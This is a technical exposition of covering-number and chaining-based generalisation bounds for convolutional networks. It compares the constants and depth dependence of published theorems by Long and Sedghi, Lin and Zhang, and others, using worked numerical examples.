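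In Kumar and Deb's entropy bound, the number of trainable parameters and the depth multiply a logarithm, and the width of the network appears only inside the logarithm. They measure a change in the weights by the largest change in any one of them, which copying does not increase. But copying a list m times multiplies its Euclidean length by √m, so the factor √m depends partly on how one measures the weights. The depth appears in front of the logarithm whenever each layer may stretch its input by a constant factor above 1, because the logarithm of a product of L equal factors is L times the logarithm of one. Long and Sedghi avoid this factor of depth by limiting the total distance β.

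### Composing the layers

Errors in one layer change the input to the next, so combining the covers takes care. Graf and colleagues state the rule for two stages, with f from a class F and g from a class G whose members stretch distances by a factor of at most s. They first cover F on the sample with radius ε₁. For each representative v in that cover, they then cover G with radius ε₂, measuring distance on the outputs that v produces from the sample.

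To approximate the composition g(f(x)), first pick a representative v within ε₁ of f, and then a representative w within ε₂ of g on the outputs of v. The total error has two parts:

- replacing f with v inside g costs at most sε₁;
- replacing g with w on the outputs of v costs at most ε₂.

The pairs (v, w) therefore form a cover of radius sε₁ + ε₂. Their number is at most the size of the first cover times the largest size of a second cover, so the entropies add.

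Applied repeatedly, the rule covers a whole network. If the nonlinearities do not increase distances, an error of εᵢ in layer i reaches the output multiplied by the operator norms of all later layers. Lin and Zhang divide the total error ε into shares α₁, …, α_L that add up to 1, and set

εᵢ = αᵢε / (product of sₗ over l > i).

Early layers thus need finer covers, because more layers come after them to amplify their errors. They also have shorter inputs to deal with: the input to layer i has length at most ‖X‖ times the product of sₗ over l < i, where X is the matrix of the training inputs. Together the earlier and later layers contribute every operator norm except that of layer i itself, and the result is

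log N ≤ Σ cᵢrᵢ log( 1 + 2aᵢ√mᵢ ‖X‖ ∏ₗ≠ᵢ sₗ / (αᵢε) ).

The numbers cᵢrᵢ add up to the weight count W. Each logarithm contains the product of the other layers' operator norms, a product that Long and Sedghi bound by e^β.

Dividing the error equally among L layers adds about log L per weight to the entropy bound, or 2.3 for ten layers. If the layers differ in size, the larger ones should receive larger shares, because a small share increases the bound for every weight in the layer. When the logarithms are large, shares proportional to the layers' weight counts are close to optimal. Lin and Zhang choose other shares because they first replace log(1 + x) with the larger but more convenient √x. This gives a compact formula but a considerably looser bound. At x = 1,000,000, the logarithm is 13.8 and the square root is 1,000. The entropy bound also no longer grows logarithmically as ε shrinks.

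The representatives must also satisfy the operator norm limits, or the inputs to later layers could be longer than the argument allows. This is easy to arrange for covers that come from the volume argument. A largest packing of the filters that satisfy both the length and operator norm limits is also a cover of those filters, and all its members satisfy both limits. It obeys the same volume bound because it lies in the same ball. Graf and colleagues build their covers differently and have to double the radius to keep the representatives within the limits.

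### Residual connections

Many modern convolutional networks contain residual blocks. A residual block computes g(x) + h(x), where h consists of a few ordinary layers and g is a shortcut around them, often the identity map g(x) = x. Neither Long and Sedghi's product nor Lin and Zhang's formula applies directly to these networks, because both assume that the layers form a single chain.

Graf and colleagues add a second rule for sums. If v is within ε₁ of g and w is within ε₂ of h, then v + w is within ε₁ + ε₂ of g + h. The covering number of the sums at radius ε₁ + ε₂ is therefore at most the product of the two covering numbers. Alternating between the two rules gives a bound for any network built from sums and compositions. The paper has a similar rule for networks that join the outputs of several layers into one longer list.

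A fixed shortcut has no weights, so adding it to every member of a cover of h gives a cover of the block with the same size and radius. But the shortcut affects how much the block can amplify errors from earlier layers. If the layers in h together stretch distances by at most s, a block with an identity shortcut can stretch them by up to 1 + s. With s = 1, ten blocks can amplify an error by up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024, whereas the same layers without shortcuts would not amplify it. The shortcuts therefore add at most the natural logarithm of 1,024, about 6.9, to the bound per weight, and they don't change the exponent.

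### Image size

In the first route, neither W nor B depends on the number of pixels. In the second route, the number of positions m appears inside the logarithm as √m, but the sharper count of windows removes it. Doubling the height and width of the maps doubles √m, which adds at most log 2, about 0.7, per weight.

This independence requires a fixed limit on the input's Euclidean norm. If each pixel's brightness has a fixed range instead, doubling an image's height and width can double its norm. The limits χ in the first route and ‖X‖ in the second then double, which again adds 0.7 per weight. So image size can affect both bounds, but only logarithmically.

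In a dense layer, by contrast, doubling the height and width of the input and output maps quadruples the number of entries in each map, and so multiplies the number of weights by sixteen.

### Ten layers with 256 channels

Consider ten convolutional layers with 3 by 3 windows and 256 channels throughout, acting on 32 by 32 maps. A map consists of 32 × 32 × 256 = 262,144 numbers. One layer has 3 × 3 × 256 × 256 = 589,824 weights, and the network has W = 5,898,240. To see where the saving comes from, compare three kinds of layer that turn one such map into another:

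| Kind of layer | Weights per layer |
|---|---|
| Dense, with a weight for every input–output pair | about 69 billion |
| 3 by 3 windows, with separate weights at every position | about 604 million |
| 3 by 3 windows, with the same weights at every position | 589,824 |

Restricting each output to a small window reduces the number of weights by a factor of about 114. Sharing the weights among the 1,024 positions reduces it by another factor of 1,024, for a total of about 116,500. Since the weight count is the exponent of the covering number, the entropy bound shrinks by the same factor if B stays the same.

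With β = 5, λ = 10 and ε = 0.1, Long and Sedghi's cover has B = 50e⁵ ≈ 7,400 and log(3B/ε) ≈ 12.3, so the entropy is at most about 73 million. For ten dense layers with the same B, the bound would be about 8.5 trillion.

For Lin and Zhang's cover, let each layer have operator norm at most 1.5. Each filter then has length at most 1.5 too, because away from the edges of the image, each row of the layer's matrix contains all the weights of one filter, and no row can be longer than the operator norm. The 256 filters together therefore have length at most 1.5 × √256 = 24. To approximate the loss to within 0.1 when λ = 10, the scores must be accurate to 0.01. With inputs of length at most 1 and equal shares of the error, the logarithm is about 17.9, and the entropy bound is about 106 million. Replacing √m with k lowers the bound to about 92 million.

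The two classes are not identical, so the totals are only roughly comparable, but the first route gives the smaller one here. Its cover is also accurate for every possible input, not just for the training sample. The second route is more flexible because it can combine layers of different types and sizes, as long as each has its own cover.

### Why batch normalisation does not fit

Many convolutional networks use batch normalisation, which during training subtracts each channel's mean over a small batch of images and divides by the channel's standard deviation. The network's output for one image then depends on the other images in the batch, whereas the covers require the network to be a function of a single input.

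After training, the network uses stored averages in place of the batch's own mean and standard deviation. Normalisation then scales and shifts each channel by fixed amounts, which Graf and colleagues say their theory could handle in principle. But the scaling can be large. A channel with a standard deviation of 0.01 is multiplied by 100. If this happened in all ten layers of the example, B could grow by a factor of 10²⁰, which would add 46 to log B, about five times its original value of 8.9. Limiting the scaling would keep B small, but it could prevent the network from normalising channels with little variation.

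Normalisation cannot be treated as a fixed nonlinearity like ReLU, because it is not Lipschitz. It removes a filter's length and keeps only its direction. Reversing the sign of every weight in a filter of length 0.001 moves the filter by only 0.002, yet it reverses the sign of the normalised output and leaves its magnitude unchanged. A shorter filter moves even less, with the same effect on the output, so no finite B can bound the change in output by the change in the filter. In practice, software adds a small constant to the variance before dividing. This makes B finite, but it can still be very large.

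Graf and colleagues removed batch normalisation from the 18-layer residual network in their experiments to satisfy the assumptions of their bounds, and the test error rose noticeably. They also note that very deep networks are hard to train without normalisation layers, so some of the deepest networks in use are among those that these covers describe least well.

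## How a cover becomes a bound, by a union bound or by chaining

The elementary way to turn a cover into a bound is to apply the result for finite classes to the cover's members. For a (B, d)-Lipschitz parameterised class this gives a bound of order √(d log(Bn) / n). Chaining, which uses many covers of different radii, removes the log n, but its constants are so large that the elementary bound is often smaller in practice.

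### One cover and a union bound

Let G be a (B, d)-Lipschitz parameterised class of losses with values between 0 and 1. Let g₁, …, g_N in G form an ε-cover of G, where the distance between two losses is their largest difference over all inputs.

1. The bound for finite classes is a union bound: it adds up the failure probabilities of the N members. With probability at least 1 − δ, every gᵢ has a gap of at most √((log N + log(1/δ)) / 2n).
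2. Any g in G lies within ε of some gᵢ. Its expected loss is at most ε above that of gᵢ, and its average loss on the training sample is at most ε below.
3. The gap of g therefore exceeds the gap of gᵢ by at most 2ε.

Since log N is at most d log(3B/ε), every g in G satisfies

gap(g) ≤ 2ε + √( (d log(3B/ε) + log(1/δ)) / 2n ).

The list must not depend on the training sample, because Hoeffding's inequality applies only to functions fixed in advance. This allows a cover in the largest difference but rules out one in the distance on the sample.

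For example, with d = 1,000 weights, B = 100, n = 1,000,000 examples, ε = 0.001 and 95% confidence, the entropy bound is 1,000 × log 300,000, or about 12,600, and log(1/δ) adds only 3. The square-root term is 0.079 and the discretisation term 2ε is 0.002, so every loss in the class has a gap of at most about 0.081. For one function fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound of 0.0012.

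The bound changes little with ε. It is 0.092 at ε = 0.01 and 0.087 at ε = 0.0001, and the best ε, near 0.0016, improves on 0.081 only in the fourth decimal place. The bound also grows slowly with B, from 0.081 at B = 100 to 0.120 at B = e²⁰, about 485 million.

Petersen and Zech prove a theorem of this type with ε equal to a power of 1/n, and they choose ε = 1/√n for fully connected networks. The logarithm then becomes log(3B) + ½ log n. In the example, log(3B) is 5.7 and ½ log n is 6.9, so more than half of the entropy comes from the fineness of the cover.

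That part of the bound looks avoidable. Two losses that differ by at most 0.001 have gaps that differ by at most 0.002, so they tend to have large gaps on the same samples. The union bound adds up their failure probabilities as if the failures never coincided. Halving ε multiplies the bound on the length of the list by 2¹⁰⁰⁰, but the new members are nearly copies of the old ones.

### Massart's lemma

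Chaining takes advantage of the overlap by paying for the difference between two neighbouring functions instead of paying for each function in full. It needs a version of the union bound in which small functions cost less than large ones. Massart's finite-class lemma supplies it. Let A be a finite set of functions whose root-mean-square value on the sample is at most r, and let σ₁, …, σₙ be random signs. Then

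average over the signs of [ max over a in A of (1/n) Σ σᵢ a(zᵢ) ] ≤ r √(2 log|A| / n).

The proof is short. Write X_a for the signed average of a. For any t > 0, the average of exp(tX_a) over the signs is at most exp(t²r²/2n). The exponential of t times the largest X_a is at most the sum of exp(tX_a) over all members of A, so its average is at most |A| exp(t²r²/2n). By Jensen's inequality, the average of the maximum is at most the logarithm of this number divided by t, which is

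log|A| / t + tr²/2n.

Choosing t = √(2n log|A|) / r makes the two terms equal and gives the lemma.

The bound is proportional to the size r but grows only as the square root of the logarithm of the number of functions, |A|. A million functions of size 0.01 therefore give a much smaller bound than ten functions of size 1, since r√(2 log|A|) is about 0.05 for the first set and 2.1 for the second.

### Linking covers at successive scales

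The aim is now to bound the Rademacher complexity R(G), the average over random signs of the best correlation that a member of G achieves with them. Suppose every function in G has root-mean-square value at most c on the sample. Set ε₀ = c, ε₁ = c/2, ε₂ = c/4 and so on, and choose a smallest cover of G at each radius, in the distance on the sample. At radius c one function is enough, the zero function. For each g, let πⱼ(g) be a member of the cover at radius εⱼ that lies within εⱼ of g. Then g is a telescoping sum:

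g = π₀(g) + [π₁(g) − π₀(g)] + … + [πₘ(g) − πₘ₋₁(g)] + [g − πₘ(g)].

Each bracket except the last links one approximation to the next finer one. We can bound each part's contribution to the Rademacher complexity separately.

- The starting point π₀(g) is zero for every g, so it contributes nothing.
- The link at scale j has size at most εⱼ + εⱼ₋₁ = 3εⱼ, by the triangle inequality. It joins a member of one cover to a member of another, so there are at most N(G, εⱼ)² different links. Massart's lemma bounds their contribution by 3εⱼ √(4 log N(G, εⱼ) / n), which equals 6εⱼ √(log N(G, εⱼ) / n).
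- The remainder g − πₘ(g) has size at most εₘ and cannot correlate with any signs by more than that.

To turn the sum over scales into an integral, note that εⱼ is twice the distance between εⱼ and εⱼ₊₁. The covering number grows as the radius shrinks, so the integral of √log N over that interval is at least its length times √log N(G, εⱼ). The factor 6 becomes 12. If the links stop at the last m for which εₘ₊₁ is at least a chosen cut-off α, then εₘ₊₂ is below α and εₘ is below 4α. The result is Dudley's bound:

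R(G) ≤ 4α + (12/√n) ∫ from α to c/2 of √(log N(G, u)) du.

Sonoda and colleagues proved this inequality in Lean, with the same constants and steps. They trace the idea to Dudley's 1967 use of entropy integrals to study Gaussian processes. They also mention a second Lean library, written largely by AI and released in early 2026, that has its own entropy integral.

The covers in Dudley's bound may depend on the sample, unlike the single cover in the union bound, because Massart's lemma averages over the signs while the sample stays fixed. Dudley's bound therefore works with covers that are accurate only on the training examples, such as those of Lin and Zhang.

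In the example with d = 1,000, subtracting ½ from every loss leaves the Rademacher complexity unchanged and makes c = ½. The links at radius 1/4 then contribute 0.126 to the bound, those at 1/8 contribute 0.066 and those at 1/16 contribute 0.035. Each halving of the radius increases the entropy a little but halves the length of the links, so the finest scales add almost nothing.

### Evaluating the integral

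For a (B, d)-Lipschitz parameterised class with B at least 1, the entropy is at most d log(3B/u) at every radius u up to 1. Losses between 0 and 1 have c at most 1, so it is safe to integrate up to 1. The logarithm splits into log(3B) + log(1/u), and the square root of a sum is at most the sum of the square roots. The integral of √log(1/u) from 0 to 1 is √π/2, or about 0.89. Therefore

∫ from 0 to 1 of √(d log(3B/u)) du ≤ √d ( √log(3B) + √π/2 ).

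The integral converges at zero, so the cut-off α can shrink to nothing, and

R(G) ≤ 12 √(d/n) ( √log(3B) + √π/2 ).

The sample size now appears only in √(d/n). The log n of the one-cover bound has gone.

If B is below 1, the class is smaller than its range allows. Every loss in it lies within B of the loss at the centre of the parameter ball, which for a convolutional network is the loss of the initial network. Subtracting this fixed function gives a class with c = B, and the integral can stop at B. Substituting u = Bt shows that it is at most B√d (√log 3 + √π/2). A single formula covers both cases:

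R(G) ≤ 12 √(d/n) × min(B, 1) × ( √log(3 max(B, 1)) + √π/2 ).

The bound is linear in B when B is small and grows like √log B when B is large.

### How a factor of B slips in

Long and Sedghi do not use Dudley's integral for their main bound. They remark that applying it "in the standard way" gives an exponentially worse dependence on B, and the bound they derive from it is proportional to B√(d/n). For a network at distance β from its initial weights, B contains the factor e^β, so this bound grows exponentially with β. The formula above depends on B only through √log B, so chaining itself cannot be the cause of the worse dependence.

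It comes from the last step of the calculation. Substituting s = log(3B/u) turns the integral over u from 0 to 1 into

3B ∫ from log(3B) to ∞ of √s e^(−s) ds.

The exponential is at most 1/(3B) on this range, which cancels the factor of 3B in front. Extending the integral down to s = 0 makes it exactly √π/2 but loses this cancellation, so the bound becomes 3B√π/2. In terms of the radius, the extension means integrating u up to 3B instead of 1. At a radius of 1 or more, one ball contains every loss, so the true entropy is zero, but the formula d log(3B/u) stays positive until u reaches 3B.

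At B = e²⁰ the two evaluations differ enormously:

| Evaluation of the integral, divided by √d | Value at B = e²⁰ | Examples per weight for R(G) ≤ 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at u = 1 | 5.5 | about 430,000 |
| Extend to u = 3B | 1.3 billion | about 2.4 × 10²² |

Both practices occur in recent work. *FREPix* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares two designs for a network that generates images. It assumes an entropy of m log(A/ε), where m is an effective dimension, and extends the substituted integral down to zero, which leaves a factor A in front of √m. It concludes that the design with the smaller total dimension term has the smaller bound. This conclusion still holds, because the same A multiplies both bounds, but each bound is larger than necessary by a factor of about A/√log A when A is large.

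Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Bounds for Transformer Channel Decoders*, study networks that correct errors in transmitted messages. They stop the integral at the largest distance that the range of the outputs permits, so their Lipschitz constant appears only inside a logarithm. They then bound the integrand by its largest value, which occurs at the lower limit of the integral, rather than integrating it. Because that limit shrinks as the sample grows, the sample size returns to the logarithm. A union bound over one cover would give the same kind of logarithm with a constant of 1/√2 in place of 12.

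### Giné and Guillou's inequality

In place of the linear form, Long and Sedghi use an inequality by Giné and Guillou (2001), in *On consistency of kernel density estimators for randomly censored data*. *Uniform limit theorems for wavelet density estimators* (2008) states it in a convenient form. Consider functions with mean zero, absolute value at most U and standard deviation at most σ. Suppose that (AU/ε)^v balls of radius ε cover the class, whatever distribution of inputs defines the root-mean-square distance. Then the expected value of the largest sample average in the class is at most a universal constant times

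σ √( v log(AU/σ) / n ) + v U log(AU/σ) / n.

This applies to losses between 0 and 1 after subtracting each loss's expected value, with U = 1, σ at most ½, v = d, and A a fixed multiple of B. For B of at least 5, the square-root term is of order √(d log B / n). The other term is smaller as long as d log B is below n. If d log B exceeds n, a bound of this order can hold trivially, since no gap is larger than 1.

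This controls the average of the worst gap over samples. Replacing one training example moves the worst gap by at most 1/n, and McDiarmid's inequality, a concentration result for functions with this property, shows that the worst gap exceeds its average by more than √(log(1/δ) / 2n) with probability at most δ. Altogether, for B of at least 5 and large enough n, Long and Sedghi obtain

gap(g) ≤ C √( (d log B + log(1/δ)) / n )

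with an absolute constant C that they do not compute.

The condition on B is necessary in some form. At B = 1 the logarithm is zero, and the formula would allow no dependence on the number of weights at all. For smaller B they fall back on the linear form,

gap(g) ≤ C ( B √(d/n) + √(log(1/δ) / n) ),

which holds for every B. It is the better bound when training barely changes the network. With a loss of Lipschitz constant 10 and a distance from initialisation of 0.001, B is about 0.01, and the term for the number of weights shrinks to a hundredth of √(d/n). As B goes to zero the class collapses to a single function, and only the confidence term remains, as it should.

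Stopping Dudley's integral at the right radius gives the same dependence on B as these two forms, up to constants, so Giné and Guillou's separate inequality is not needed to keep the logarithm. Its proof seems to rely on the same idea. *Concentration inequalities and asymptotic results for ratio type empirical processes*, which treats more general entropy bounds, uses an entropy integral in the corresponding derivation that ends at twice the largest root-mean-square value in the class. Giné and Guillou's inequality adds the factor σ, which makes the bound smaller for losses that vary little from one example to the next.

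Its explicit versions have very large constants. *Adaptive estimation of a distribution function and its density in sup-norm loss* (2008) gives 30√2 for the square-root term and 2,700 for the other, and *Fully explicit large deviation inequalities for empirical processes* (2015) gives 30√2 and 7,200. With d = 1,000, B = 100, n = 1,000,000 and σ = ½, the smaller pair of constants gives a bound of about 1.9 + 21.6 = 23.5 on an average gap that cannot exceed 1.

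### What chaining gains

Dudley's bound also does badly on this example. With the integral taken up to 1, the formula gives a Rademacher complexity of at most 1.24. Symmetrisation doubles this, and the confidence term adds 0.004, so the bound on the gap is 2.49. Subtracting ½ from every loss allows the integral to stop at ¼, which reduces its value from about 3.3√d to 0.71√d. The bound falls to 0.54, which is not vacuous but is almost seven times the 0.081 from a single cover and a union bound.

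Most of the difference comes from the factor of 24 in front of the integral. This is the product of 2 from symmetrisation, 3 from the length of the links, √4 = 2 from counting pairs and applying Massart's lemma, and 2 from passing from a sum to an integral. Chaining removes a log n from the one-cover bound, but this saves little because the log n is under a square root and grows extremely slowly. With B = 100 and these constants, the sample would need roughly 10⁵⁰⁰ examples before chaining gave the smaller bound. More careful chaining could lower the constants, but for a class with logarithmic entropy it can never save more than a factor of order √log n.

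Chaining matters much more for the norm-based covers described earlier, whose entropy is A²/ε². These covers are accurate on the sample, so the fair comparison is between two bounds on the Rademacher complexity. With one cover and Massart's lemma, and with ½ subtracted from every loss,

R(G) ≤ ε + A / (ε√(2n)).

Increasing ε raises the first term and lowers the second. The bound is smallest when ε is proportional to n^(−1/4), where it is about 1.7 √A n^(−1/4). Halving it requires sixteen times as many examples.

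In Dudley's bound the integrand is A/u, and its integral from α to ¼ is A log(1/(4α)). This grows without limit as α goes to zero, so here the cut-off is indispensable. The best choice is α = 3A/√n, which gives

R(G) ≤ (12A/√n) ( 1 + log(√n / 12A) ).

Apart from the logarithm, the rate has improved from n^(−1/4) to n^(−1/2). For A = 1 the two bounds compare as follows:

| n | One cover | Chaining |
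|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 0.168 | 0.374 |
| 10⁶ | 0.053 | 0.065 |
| 10⁸ | 0.017 | 0.0093 |
| 10¹⁰ | 0.0053 | 0.0012 |

Even here, the constants delay the benefit until the sample has several million examples, and this threshold grows in proportion to A². Above it, the benefit keeps increasing with sample size, unlike with logarithmic entropy.

If a class satisfies both kinds of entropy bound, chaining can combine them, whereas a single cover must use one or the other. The integrand at each radius needs only a valid bound on the entropy at that radius, so one can use the norm-based bound for coarse covers and the weight count for fine ones. In the earlier comparison, with A = 100, B = 100 and 100,000 weights, the two entropy bounds cross near ε = 0.113. The weight count alone gives an integral of about 224 up to ¼, and switching to the norm-based bound above the crossing lowers it to about 186.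 Using the weight count at small radii also removes the divergence at zero, so the combined bound needs no cut-off and has no log n.

### When the training loss is close to zero

Hoeffding's inequality treats a loss that is almost always zero like one that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Yet an average of n losses fluctuates much less in the former case, because a loss between 0 and 1 with mean L has variance at most L. Chernoff's inequality takes this into account. For one loss g fixed in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ,

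L(g) − L̂(g) ≤ √( 2L(g) log(1/δ) / n ).

This is smaller than Hoeffding's limit whenever L(g) is below ¼. A union bound over the N members of a cover replaces log(1/δ)/n with

κ = (log N + log(1/δ)) / n.

The unknown L(g) now appears on both sides. To isolate it, choose a number η > 0 and use the fact that √(2Lκ) is at most τL + κ/(2τ) for every τ > 0. With τ = η/(1 + η), rearranging gives

L(g) ≤ (1 + η) L̂(g) + (1 + η)² κ / (2η)

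for every member of the cover. Passing from the cover to the whole class adds (2 + η)ε. With ε = 1/n, the entropy is at most d log(3Bn), and every g in G satisfies

L(g) ≤ (1 + η) L̂(g) + C ( d log(Bn) + log(1/δ) ) / n,

where C depends only on η. Long and Sedghi state this relative-error form and take it from standard theory. It multiplies the training loss by a factor slightly above 1, and in return the remaining term falls like 1/n instead of 1/√n.

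In the same example, with η = 1, ε = 0.001 and a training loss of zero, κ is 0.0126. The expected loss is then at most 2κ + 3ε, or about 0.028, compared with 0.081 from Hoeffding's inequality. With 100 million examples, the relative form with ε = 1/n gives 0.0005, and the Hoeffding form with ε = 1/√n gives 0.0088. If the training loss in the original example is 1%, the relative form gives 0.048 and the Hoeffding form gives 0.091.

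Chaining does not entirely remove the sample size from the logarithm. Giné and Guillou's inequality contains the factor log(B/σ). For losses with a mean of about d/n, σ can be as small as √(d/n), so this factor again grows with n/d. A larger sample helps in this regime by making smaller losses detectable, but distinguishing those losses requires a finer cover.

Long and Sedghi point out that logarithmic entropy is particularly valuable here. If the entropy is A²/ε², the same argument requires balancing ε against A²/(nε²), and the best choice of ε gives a rate of only n^(−1/3). Setting ε = 1/n would make the entropy proportional to n² and the bound useless. If the entropy is d log(3B/ε), setting ε = 1/n adds only log n to the entropy per weight.

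The relative form requires d log(Bn) to be well below n, so a training loss of zero does not help a network with more weights than examples. It also requires the training ramp loss to be close to zero. A larger λ makes this easier to achieve. It also increases B proportionally, but raising λ from 10 to 1,000 adds only 4.6 to log(Bn).

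## The main theorems for convolutional networks

The conversion turns the weight count W and the constant B from the covering argument into a bound on the generalisation gap, so proving a theorem for convolutional networks now takes little more than substituting for W and B. Three papers prove such theorems. Their bounds all grow like √W but differ in how they handle the product of the layers' operator norms, which can grow exponentially with depth.

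### Three bounds for networks near their initial weights

Long and Sedghi's basic theorem concerns the network of L convolutional layers described earlier, with inputs of length at most 1 and initial operator norms of 1. The loss lies between 0 and 1 and has Lipschitz constant λ ≥ 1. For the networks within distance β of the initial weights, d = W and B = βλe^β, so

log B = β + log λ + log β ≤ 2β + log λ.

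Inserting this into the conversions gives three bounds. Each holds with probability at least 1 − δ simultaneously for every network f in the class. The paper does not specify the constant C.

- Relative-error form, for any η > 0, with C depending on η: L(f) ≤ (1 + η) L̂(f) + C ( W(β + log(λn)) + log(1/δ) ) / n.
- Square-root form, for β ≥ 5: gap(f) ≤ C √( (W(β + log λ) + log(1/δ)) / n ).
- Linear form, for β < 5: gap(f) ≤ C ( βλ √(W/n) + √(log(1/δ) / n) ).

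The constant C in the linear form has to be large. The conversion gives B√(W/n), and C must absorb the factor e^β in B, which can approach e⁵, or about 148. The linear form is rarely necessary, because the conversion behind the square-root form requires only B ≥ 5, not β ≥ 5. With λ = 10, B ≥ 5 holds from β ≈ 0.35. At β = 1 and λ = 10, ignoring constants, the linear form gives 10√(W/n), whereas √(W log B / n) is only 1.8√(W/n).

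Depth enters the square-root form twice, because W = Lk²c² is proportional to L and β is a sum over L layers. Suppose each layer moves by 0.5. Ten layers then have β = 5 and can amplify an error by up to 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. A hundred layers have β = 50 and can amplify it by up to 1.5¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10¹⁷. The square-root form depends on this factor only through its logarithm, which is at most β, whereas a bound proportional to the factor itself would be useless for the deeper network. Going from ten layers to a hundred multiplies W and β by ten each, so the bound grows about tenfold. If β stays the same as the network gets deeper, the bound grows only like √L.

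The product of norms can appear inside a logarithm because the loss never exceeds 1, however large the scores become. The product determines how finely the cover must divide the weights, but not how far the average loss can fluctuate.

Evaluating β for a trained network requires the operator norm of each layer's change, which the Fourier method described earlier computes for wrap-around convolutions. Long and Sedghi point out that the sum of the absolute changes in all the weights can replace β in the theorem. A single weight w only shifts an image and multiplies it by w, so its operator norm is at most |w|. By the triangle inequality, the operator norm of a layer's change is then at most the sum of the absolute changes in its weights. This sum is easier to compute but can be far larger. If training changes each of the 5,898,240 weights in the ten-layer network with 256 channels by 0.0001,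 the sum is 590, while the distance from initialisation is at most 2.3.

### Measuring the distance after training

The theorem requires us to choose β before seeing the data. The distance D that a network travels depends on the training sample, so we cannot simply set β = D afterwards.

Long and Sedghi get around this with a second union bound, over the values βⱼ = 5 × 2ʲ, that is 10, 20, 40 and so on. They allow the bound for βⱼ to fail with probability δ/(2j²). These probabilities add up to about 0.82δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ all the bounds hold together. After training, one can then use the smallest βⱼ that is at least D. For D ≥ 5 it is at most 2D, and the result is

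gap(f) ≤ C √( (W(D + log λ) + log(1/δ)) / n ),

apart from a term of order log log D. That term is tiny. A network with D = 100 falls under β₅ = 160, and the smaller failure probability adds log 50, or about 3.9, to a numerator in which W may be in the millions.

Rounding β up loosens the result much more than the union bound does. For a network with D = 81, we round β up to 160, which nearly doubles the dominant term. If the grid were the positive integers, with the same failure probabilities, β would be 81 and the union bound would add only 9.5 to the numerator. Since λ also appears only inside a logarithm, a further grid lets one choose the margin parameter after training with a similarly small increase in the bound.

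### Dense layers, pooling and larger initial weights

The general theorem uses the relaxed assumptions described earlier, with inputs of length up to χ and initial operator norms up to 1 + ν, and it also lets the loss range from 0 to M. The constant becomes B = χλβ(1 + ν + β/L)^L, and whenever it is at least 5,

gap(f) ≤ C M √( (W(β + νL + log(χλβ)) + log(1/δ)) / n ).

The other two forms change in the same way.

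For fixed χ, the convolutional layers do not make the bound depend on the number of pixels, but a trainable dense layer can make it depend on image size through W. Suppose the ten-layer network on 32 by 32 maps ends in a dense layer that computes ten class scores. This layer has 262,144 inputs and so about 2.6 million weights. Doubling the height and width of the maps raises the number of weights to about 10.5 million. Many networks average each channel over all positions before the dense layer, which then has 256 inputs and 2,560 weights for any image size.

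Pooling must not increase the norm of a signal or the distance between two signals. Averages and maxima over separate blocks meet this condition. Maxima over overlapping 3 by 3 windows, spaced two pixels apart, do not, because one bright pixel can be the maximum of four windows, which gives the output twice the norm of the input. Each such pooling layer could double B, adding 0.7 to log B.

### What the unspecified constants prevent

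These theorems can't be used to compute a numerical bound, because C is unknown. The lemma behind them also applies only to "large enough" n, with a threshold that may depend on W and β, and the theorems omit this condition. The theorems therefore show how the bound changes when W doubles, but not whether it is 0.1 or 10 for a particular network and sample.

For actual numbers one has to return to a single cover and a union bound. With Long and Sedghi's cover, every n and every ε ≤ B, this gives

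gap(f) ≤ 2ε + √( (W(β + log(3βλ/ε)) + log(1/δ)) / 2n ).

For the ten-layer network with β = 5, λ = 10 and ε = 0.002, the right-hand side falls to 0.1 at about 5.2 billion examples, or 880 per weight. If the training loss is zero, the relative-error form with explicit constants guarantees an expected loss of at most 0.1 with about 2 billion examples.

### A fourth root in place of a logarithm

Lin and Zhang cover the network layer by layer, with limits aᵢ on the length of the filters and sᵢ on the operator norm. This gives an entropy of W times a logarithm. They replace the logarithm with a square root before integrating, so their entropy bound has the form √(A/ε) and the integrand in Dudley's bound is (A/ε)^(1/4).

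Their theorem is easiest to read when all L layers are alike, each with m filter positions. Collect the norms in

K = 4λχ a√m L s^(L−1).

With the constants from their proof, the theorem becomes

gap(f) ≤ 32 K^(1/4) √(W/n) + 3√(log(1/δ) / 2n).

The paper's bound contains the factor n^(−5/8), where n is the sample size, and the fourth root of the norm of the whole training set. That norm grows like √n, so its fourth root grows like n^(1/8), and the overall dependence on n is the usual n^(−1/2).

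Keeping the logarithm would have been just as easy. The entropy at radius u is at most W log((1 + K)/u), and the integral evaluated earlier gives

gap(f) ≤ 24 ( √log(1 + K) + √π/2 ) √(W/n) + 3√(log(1/δ) / 2n).

The table compares the factors that multiply √(W/n), for layers with 256 channels, s = 1.5, a = 24, √m = 32, λ = 10 and χ = 1:

| Layers | K | Factor with the fourth root | Factor with the logarithm |
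|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 × 10⁷ | 1,900 | 118 |
| 100 | 8 × 10²³ | 31 million | 199 |

The substitution makes the main term about 16 times larger for ten layers, so the same guarantee requires about 250 times as many examples. For a hundred layers, it makes the theorem useless.

Lin and Zhang summarise their bound's dependence on depth as L^(3/4)/√n. This counts only the explicit powers of L, which are L^(1/2) from √W and L^(1/4) from K. K also contains the factor s^(L−1), so the summary is accurate only if the layers have operator norms of about 1 or less.

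The bound grows with image size as m^(1/8), so doubling the height and width of the maps raises it by 19%, whereas the bound with the logarithm barely changes. Image size matters far more if only the filters' lengths are known and not the operator norms. Lin and Zhang prove that s is at most √m a for any convolution, but using this in every layer multiplies the bound by m^(L/8), which is about 5,800 for ten layers with 1,024 positions. They acknowledge that this step is loose. For windows one pixel apart, the sharper count of windows used earlier lowers the limit on s to ka, which does not depend on image size.

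Lin and Zhang give tighter bounds on the operator norm for two kinds of convolution that need less computation and are common in networks designed for phones. A pointwise convolution uses 1 by 1 windows, and its operator norm equals that of the small matrix of its weights. In a depthwise convolution, each filter acts on a single channel, and the operator norm is at most the largest sum of absolute weights in any filter.

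### A smaller count for low-rank filters

Zhou and Feng (2018), in *Understanding Generalization and Optimization Performance of Deep CNNs*, proved a bound that depends on the weights' norms only through logarithms, two years before Long and Sedghi's paper appeared at a conference. Their network has convolutional layers with sigmoid nonlinearities and pooling over p by p blocks, followed by a dense layer and a softmax that turns scores into probabilities. The loss is half the squared distance between these probabilities and the correct label.

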